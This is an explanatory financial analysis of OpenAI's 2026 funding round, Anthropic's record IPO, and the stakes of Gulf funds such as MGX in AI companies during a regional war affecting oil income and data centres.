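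The missing $9 billion does not threaten OpenAI in the short term. The company had at least $100 billion at the end of September, and $9 billion would cover about two months of the cash burn it expected in the fourth quarter. But the shortfall makes the $1.25 trillion valuation less convincing. The investors who accepted that price were buying less than 1% of the company, so it was tested on a much smaller stake than the March price, at which investors bought about 14%.

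The size of the round also affects when OpenAI lists. A person familiar with the September talks told Bloomberg that extra private money could let the company list one or two quarters later. Raising less could bring the listing forward, although OpenAI has enough cash to wait well beyond June 2027 and could also borrow more.

### Anthropic's IPO as a test of public demand

Anthropic's listing on 19 November is the closest available test of whether public investors would buy OpenAI's shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the largest IPO on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion that Faisal says was first expected.

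The banks running the sale used an option to buy another 147 million shares at $83 each, which added about $12 billion and brought the total raised from $81 billion to roughly $93 billion. Faisal's figure of more than $100 billion fits only if Anthropic also raised money in some other way at the time.

An over-allotment option normally helps to steady a new share's price, because the banks sell more shares than the company first offers and can buy the extra ones back in the market if the price falls. EconoTimes reported on 20 November that the banks had instead taken all the extra shares from the company. They therefore no longer needed to buy shares in the market, which removed that possible source of support.

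Anthropic's shares closed 17% up on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, but fell below $83 within a week, as Terrats (2026) reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini. That put Anthropic's value at around $2.2 trillion, more than it had first hoped for.

Anthropic's share sale is good evidence that public investors had plenty of money for a leading AI company, even in a poor market. They bought more than four times as much stock as OpenAI was trying to sell privately. But Anthropic had published accounts, higher revenue than OpenAI and a small operating loss. OpenAI would be asking investors to accept a loss more than twenty times as large. The early swings in Anthropic's price also support the advisers who worried about volatility, since similar swings might have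 made an OpenAI listing look like a failure in its first week.

*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's IPO. This is plausible because investors who want a stake in a leading AI developer can now buy Anthropic's shares and sell them on any trading day, while investors in OpenAI have to wait for a listing or a private sale. Anthropic's IPO may therefore have made the last $9 billion harder for OpenAI to raise.

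It can't explain the original shortfall, which the Journal reported almost three weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic's prospectus, published four days before the Journal's story, may have contributed by giving investors detailed accounts to compare with what OpenAI had told them. Some investors may also have been saving their money for Anthropic's shares.

### How the August figure affected OpenAI's case

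OpenAI's valuation rose soon after Bloomberg reported the $40 billion run rate. In early August, insiders sold shares at the March valuation of $852 billion. By mid-September, investors were offering to buy at $1.2 trillion, 41% more. The round ultimately valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, which was below the company's target but above that first offer, and 25% more than the $1 trillion Altman had sought for the IPO in June.

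The August figure probably contributed to this increase, because it was the first public sign that sales had accelerated sharply after a slow spring. It can't have been the only cause, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and cited rising demand for Codex in arguing for a higher price. Large investors had probably also seen newer and more detailed numbers than the one Bloomberg published.

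The figure did much less to persuade investors to commit large sums. In the autumn they complained about OpenAI's cash burn, its valuation and how little they could see of its finances, and a higher run rate doesn't resolve any of these. The October correction from $70 billion to $50 billion made investors more suspicious of annualised figures in general, and growth stalled while OpenAI was still trying to fill the round.

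The higher valuation may also make the listing harder. In June, an IPO at $1 trillion would have been a gain for everyone who had invested at $852 billion, but it would mean a loss of about 20% for those who bought at $1.25 trillion in the autumn. OpenAI could still list at that price, but it would have to explain to new shareholders why its value had fallen since its last private round.

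## What the figure meant for Gulf investors

Funds from the United Arab Emirates were among the investors who bought OpenAI shares at the autumn price, and one of them had been buying since 2024. ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приносит $40 млрд* (2026), a Russian news agency's digest of Bloomberg material from 17 August, describes OpenAI's results as an important indicator for Gulf funds making long-term bets on AI. It says they must also watch the cost of building data centres and power supplies at home, where the war with Iran has made construction harder.

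ПРАЙМ doesn't name the funds or make clear whether the judgement came from Bloomberg's reporters or an analyst. It also treats a stake in OpenAI and a stake in AI generally as much the same. A fund with a stake in OpenAI gains when the company becomes more valuable, but a fund with a stake in a rival gains only if OpenAI's sales are a sign of growing demand for AI as a whole, and it may lose if OpenAI is taking the rival's customers.

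### MGX's stake in OpenAI

MGX is the Gulf fund with the clearest stake in OpenAI. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, as a dedicated AI investor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX was then working towards more than $100 billion in assets.

Press reports link MGX to four OpenAI share deals but don't give the amount it paid in any of them. The Chinese newspaper article *中东财团，巨资布局AI赛道！* (证券时报) lists MGX among the investors in the October 2024 deal, and an AFP report in Trends MENA names it in a 2025 deal. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) cites two investors who said MGX took part in the November 2026 deal. The valuations of the first and third deals come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge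 Accelerates* (2026).

| Date | Deal | MGX's reported part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion round at $157 billion | Investor |
| 2025 | Share deal, after the March round at $300 billion | Named by the press as an investor |
| March 2026 | $122 billion round at $852 billion | Co-leader of a part worth about $10 billion |
| November 2026 | First $11 billion of a round at $1.25 trillion | Investor, in a group of UAE funds |

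MGX had a smaller role in the March round than some reports suggest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reports that MGX was one of five co-leaders of the last $10 billion or so, and that at least three other investors were joining them. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) and MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI, Co-Leading OpenAI’s $122B Round* both say that it co-led the whole $122 billion.

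Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and individual investors supplied all but about $9 billion of the round, and MGX and the other investors supplied the rest. If the eight investors Bloomberg names had split that amount equally, each would have put in about $1.1 billion, though co-leaders often invest more than the others. A $2 billion investment would have bought MGX about 0.23% of OpenAI.

eWEEK's *OpenAI Pursues $50B Investment From Middle East* reported early in the year that OpenAI was seeking $50 billion from the region. In March, the Gulf directly supplied at most about a fifth of that amount.

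Abu Dhabi will also have to share any profit on the OpenAI shares in MGX's AI fund with outside investors. The fund closed on 1 July at $49 billion, $4 billion above its target, with money from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that MGX was already spending the money on OpenAI, xAI, chips and data centres.

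### Stakes in other AI companies

Most of the Gulf investments with a published size or a named owner are in OpenAI's competitors. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) listed many of them in June. Several are now shares in SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026.

| Investor | Country | Reported stake |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | UAE | Anthropic (co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 and joined a $65 billion round in May); xAI (joined a $20 billion round in early 2026) |
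| International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi | UAE | SpaceX, since 2022 |
| Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi Arabia | $3 billion in xAI, since converted into SpaceX shares |
| Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed's company | Saudi Arabia | xAI, since December 2024 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | xAI, since December 2024 |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | xAI, since December 2024 |

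For most of these investors, the August run rate was news about a competitor. It could still help them if it made buyers more willing to pay for AI shares in general.

The annual spending totals are even less useful for estimating the region's stake in OpenAI, because they don't measure holdings in the company. eWEEK reports that PIF committed $36.2 billion to AI in 2025 and that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, put $12.9 billion into AI and digital assets. The PIF figure may cover all of the fund's deals, not just those in AI, since eWEEK uses it to rank PIF as the world's largest dealmaker.

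PIF and Mubadala also made sizeable investments in the first Vision Fund run by SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. The $93 billion technology fund opened in 2017 and lost heavily on the office company WeWork. Those investments don't by themselves make PIF and Mubadala owners of OpenAI, because SoftBank joined an OpenAI funding round only in October 2024 and may have paid with other money.

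SoftBank's own shares are a more direct route. Because they trade every day, a Gulf investor can gain exposure to OpenAI without an invitation to a private round and sell without waiting for an IPO. The investor is also exposed to SoftBank's debts and other investments, and the share price has dropped sharply on bad news about OpenAI.

### How a higher run rate reaches a fund

A fund that owns unlisted shares has to estimate their value for its accounts, usually from the price investors paid in the latest funding round. A higher run rate doesn't change that estimate until it leads someone to pay more for the shares.

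In August, OpenAI's shares were still selling at the March valuation. Because sales had grown, that valuation was now 21 times the run rate, down from about 35 times. OpenAI looked cheaper, but MGX had no new price for valuing its holding until the autumn round.

The effect on a fund depends heavily on when it bought. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between October 2024 and March 2026, but the company also issued new shares, which reduced each existing holder's percentage. A $100 million investment in October 2024 would have bought about 0.064% of OpenAI. After the $40 billion round of 2025 and the $122 billion round of 2026, that stake would have shrunk to about 0.047%, worth $400 million instead of the $540 million it would have been worth without the new shares.

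The table follows $100 million invested on three dates. It ignores shares issued to employees, which would lower the gains of the earlier investors.

| Date of the investment | Value at the March 2026 price | Value at the November 2026 price | Value if OpenAI lists at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $400 million | $590 million | $470 million |
| March 2026 | $100 million | $147 million | $116 million |
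| November 2026 | – | $100 million | $79 million |

MGX bought on all three dates, so it can withstand a disappointing IPO better than a fund that first bought in November. How much better depends on how it divided its money between the rounds, which MGX hasn't disclosed.

These gains are unrealized, so MGX can't use them to pay for a power station unless it borrows against its shares or sells some of them. A large holder may struggle to find enough private buyers at the latest price. An IPO would let it sell gradually on the public market, though early shareholders usually agree not to sell for about six months after the listing. If OpenAI lists at the end of June 2027 on those terms, its Gulf shareholders could start selling around the end of that year.

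Gulf investors had expected to be able to sell sooner. In June, Fortune (2026) described SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as three huge IPOs due in 2026, and reported that Gulf funds had ordered billions of dollars' worth of SpaceX shares just before its listing. In August, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) still described an OpenAI listing that year as possible, and presented the new run rate as support for the plan.

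The IPO date also affects how much promised money OpenAI can collect. OpenAI described the $122 billion it raised in March as "committed capital", but $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If neither happens for a long time, OpenAI may have to sell more shares to other investors, which would reduce the Gulf funds' percentage stakes again.

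MGX's other large AI holdings were easier to value by December because SpaceX had been trading since June and Anthropic since November. An investor who bought into Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion had roughly doubled its money on paper by 4 December, while one who bought into OpenAI in March had gained 47%. *War in the Middle East & Rising Interest Rates Threaten the Funding* (Weber, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) describes MGX's position in Anthropic as large and mentions OpenAI and xAI after it. Anthropic's results may therefore have mattered more to MGX than OpenAI's run rate did.

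### What the war cost

The war reduced the income that pays for these investments. Gulf exporters ship much of their oil through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman, and the fighting disrupted traffic there for months. In September, Weber and colleagues estimated that the region's oil exports were at half their earlier level or less. Higher prices offset part of the loss.

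If a country exports half as much oil, the price has to double for its income to stay the same. If the price rises by only 50%, income falls by a quarter. Countries also suffered to different degrees. *GULF WEEKLY*, an economic newsletter, reported in May that oil production had fallen again in most Gulf states in April but risen slightly in the UAE. The UAE has a pipeline that bypasses the strait, and it plans to double the pipeline's capacity by 2027. Profits at Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, rose 25% in the first quarter, but that quarter includes only the start of the war.

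Oil market conditions also changed quickly. Hancock (2026) reported in early July that more than 60 million barrels of stranded oil had reached the market after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. By mid-August, renewed fighting and shipping problems were slowing the recovery, and ПРАЙМ reported a worldwide shortage of 1.8 million barrels a day that quarter, more than twice what forecasters had expected. A fund planning next year's investments could hardly rely on either month's oil income.

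The damage to data centres was more direct. At the start of the war, drones struck facilities in Bahrain and the UAE run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Amazon acknowledged in September that some customers' data was permanently lost, and the sites were still mostly offline. Permanent loss deters customers from keeping data in a place more than a temporary outage does.

Weber and colleagues expect new data centres in the region to become more expensive because owners are now discussing weapons to defend against attacks. They don't estimate how much this will add. A 5% increase would add $1.5 billion to the cost of a $30 billion project, more than MGX would have made by November on a $3 billion investment in OpenAI's March round.

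The Gulf project most closely tied to OpenAI is Stargate UAE, part of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank at a cost of around $30 billion. In June, Hancock reported that the first 200 megawatts should start operating before the end of the year and that the UAE had received its first shipment of Nvidia chips for the campus in May.

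It is unclear whether the war has delayed Stargate UAE. ПРАЙМ refers to difficulties with data centre and energy projects in the region without naming any, while Weber and colleagues note that development was officially continuing at full speed. A short delay to the first phase would have little effect on OpenAI's revenue. At OpenAI's past ratio of $10 billion of run rate per gigawatt, the phase's 200 megawatts correspond to about $2 billion, or 5% of the August figure. A delay would hurt the site's owners more, because they would have paid for buildings and chips that weren't yet earning rent.

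### Which funds pulled back

Qatar was the only large Gulf investor that had pulled back by mid-September, according to Weber and colleagues. They describe the UAE and Saudi Arabia as "charging ahead" but don't explain the difference. Geography is probably part of it, since Qatar depends on the Strait of Hormuz to export its liquefied gas.

MGX was clearly still investing. On 13 August, the day of Bloomberg's report on OpenAI, it was among the investors that closed a $5 billion funding round for the data software company Databricks at a valuation of $190 billion (Combs, 2026, *UAE's MGX co-leads Databricks strategic funding round*). MGX had also closed its $49 billion fund in the middle of the war. Some of the fund's money came from outside investors, so MGX's spending didn't depend entirely on the UAE's oil income.

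Saudi Arabia also kept spending on AI, but much of the money was for projects at home, so its enthusiasm for AI did not guarantee funding for OpenAI. *Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15bn tech deals at LEAP* (Hancock, 2026) covers the agreements the kingdom announced at a technology conference in early September. The kingdom also kept funding Humain while it cut other projects, including its futuristic new city and the LIV golf tour.

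American technology companies had reason to care which funds were still investing. Jack Selby, who runs the investor Peter Thiel's family office, said in the spring that Middle Eastern money made up 25% of capital going into AI worldwide. That share looks high given how much the Gulf funds invest. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the data company Dealroom, as cited by Ya Libnan, and a quarter of that would be $104 billion. The seven largest Gulf wealth funds invested $126 billion in all of 2025, across every kind of asset. Selby may have included money that Gulf investors had placed with American venture firms, which wouldn't appear under the Gulf investors' names.

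### The UAE's part in the autumn round

On 5 October Bloomberg reported that a group of UAE funds, including MGX, was discussing a combined investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI, according to RYT9's Thai summary, *OpenAI เจรจากองทุน UAE ระดมทุนรอบใหม่ 3 หมื่นล้านดอลลาร์*. The full $10 billion would have been a third of what OpenAI then wanted to raise. The American investment manager BlackRock was also in talks.

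RYT9 describes the UAE funds as prospective main investors, but 证券时报 writes that the round had no lead investor at that stage. A lead investor usually negotiates the price, and others join on the same terms. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that OpenAI instead set the price itself, offering the shares at a fixed valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

By 22 October the UAE investors and Coatue, an American investment firm, were leading talks at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Nears $30 Billion Funding Round* (2026), which cites CNBC. Each dollar would buy 12% more of the company than at the earlier price. The UAE group probably had the leverage to ask for this because it was offering billions while other investors were hesitating. OpenAI presented the round as an "opportunistic"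 bridge to an IPO.

At the end of October, UAE investors were still expected to anchor the round by supplying enough money to encourage others to join, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026). On 2 November, Altman met the crown prince in Abu Dhabi and signed agreements on energy, government and investment. In the main one, the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's technology across its operations under a multi-year partnership with G42, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) reports four agreements, including one with Mubadala.

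Gulf state bodies are therefore customers of OpenAI as well as shareholders. Their purchases add to the run rate that investors use to value the company, much as Amazon and Nvidia profit from both sides of their dealings with OpenAI. The effect on their shares is too small to justify buying the software. If ADNOC paid $100 million a year and investors valued OpenAI at 25 times its run rate, the contract would add $2.5 billion to OpenAI's value. A UAE group with 1% of the company would gain $25 million on paper, a quarter of one year's bill.

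By 6 November the UAE group was expected to be the round's largest investor, committing several billion dollars. *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, adds that SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments of several hundred million dollars. 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* (2026), a Chinese news brief from the same day, gives the same account. OpenAI had received the first $11 billion by then, according to the Saudi daily الاقتصادية's *"أوبن إيه آي" تجمع 11 مليار دولار بتقييم 1.25 تريليون دولار* (2026).

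The UAE group's share of that $11 billion isn't public. If SoftBank and Coatue put in less than $1 billion each, more than $9 billion came from other investors. The UAE group could have supplied nearly all of it, in line with the $10 billion discussed in October. But BlackRock, the venture firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, and the University of California's endowment had also been in talks, so the group's share could be much smaller. Even $10 billion would have bought about 0.8% of OpenAI. The total was still about $11 billion at the start of December, so the group's commitment had not brought in many other investors.

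### Whether the figure vindicated the bets

ПРАЙМ presents the $40 billion as another sign of how profitable the Gulf's AI investments could become. That reading is fair for MGX's early purchases. OpenAI's sales had grown quickly, and investors later paid nearly 50% more for its shares than they had in March. Even in an IPO at $1 trillion, the shares MGX bought in October 2024 would be worth more than four times what it paid.

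The claim is much weaker for the UAE funds' November investment. The funds paid a price that already reflected the summer's growth, and OpenAI's run rate didn't rise in the two months after September. They need OpenAI to grow enough to justify the valuation, and the August figure can't show that it will.

Owning so many parts of the same industry is also a risk. Besides its stakes in AI developers, MGX was due to become the largest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, a big American operator, after a $40 billion sale to an investor group, according to Kruppa and Gardizy's *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*. It had also bought into another data centre company with ties to OpenAI. MENA Startup Digest reports that MGX projected more than 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure capacity by 2026, over four times what OpenAI used in 2025.

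Data centre owners need tenants that can pay rent for many years, and OpenAI is a large tenant that loses money. If its sales disappoint, a fund that owns both OpenAI shares and the data centres it rents can lose on both, because the shares fall in value and OpenAI may rent less space or ask for better terms. The money the fund spent on shares may also have helped OpenAI pay its rent.

MGX has some protection against picking the wrong developer because it has invested in several competing ones. Anthropic kept growing in October while OpenAI stalled, and a data centre that OpenAI no longer needs could go to Anthropic if the location and equipment suit it. Investing in rival developers does less to protect the companies that house and supply them. On 4 December, shares in the chip rental company CoreWeave dropped sharply while Anthropic's held steady.

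The war also makes the location of the assets important. Saudi Arabia and the UAE want AI to reduce their dependence on oil. According to Hancock, Saudi Arabia hopes AI will make up 12% of its economy by the end of the decade, and the UAE is aiming for 40% by 2031. Shares in an American company like OpenAI can still reduce that dependence during a regional war, because a drone attack in the Gulf has little effect on the company's sales. But a data centre in Abu Dhabi is exposed to the same attacks that threaten oil exports, so the UAE could lose income from both at once. It might then want to sell OpenAI shares, which have no public market.
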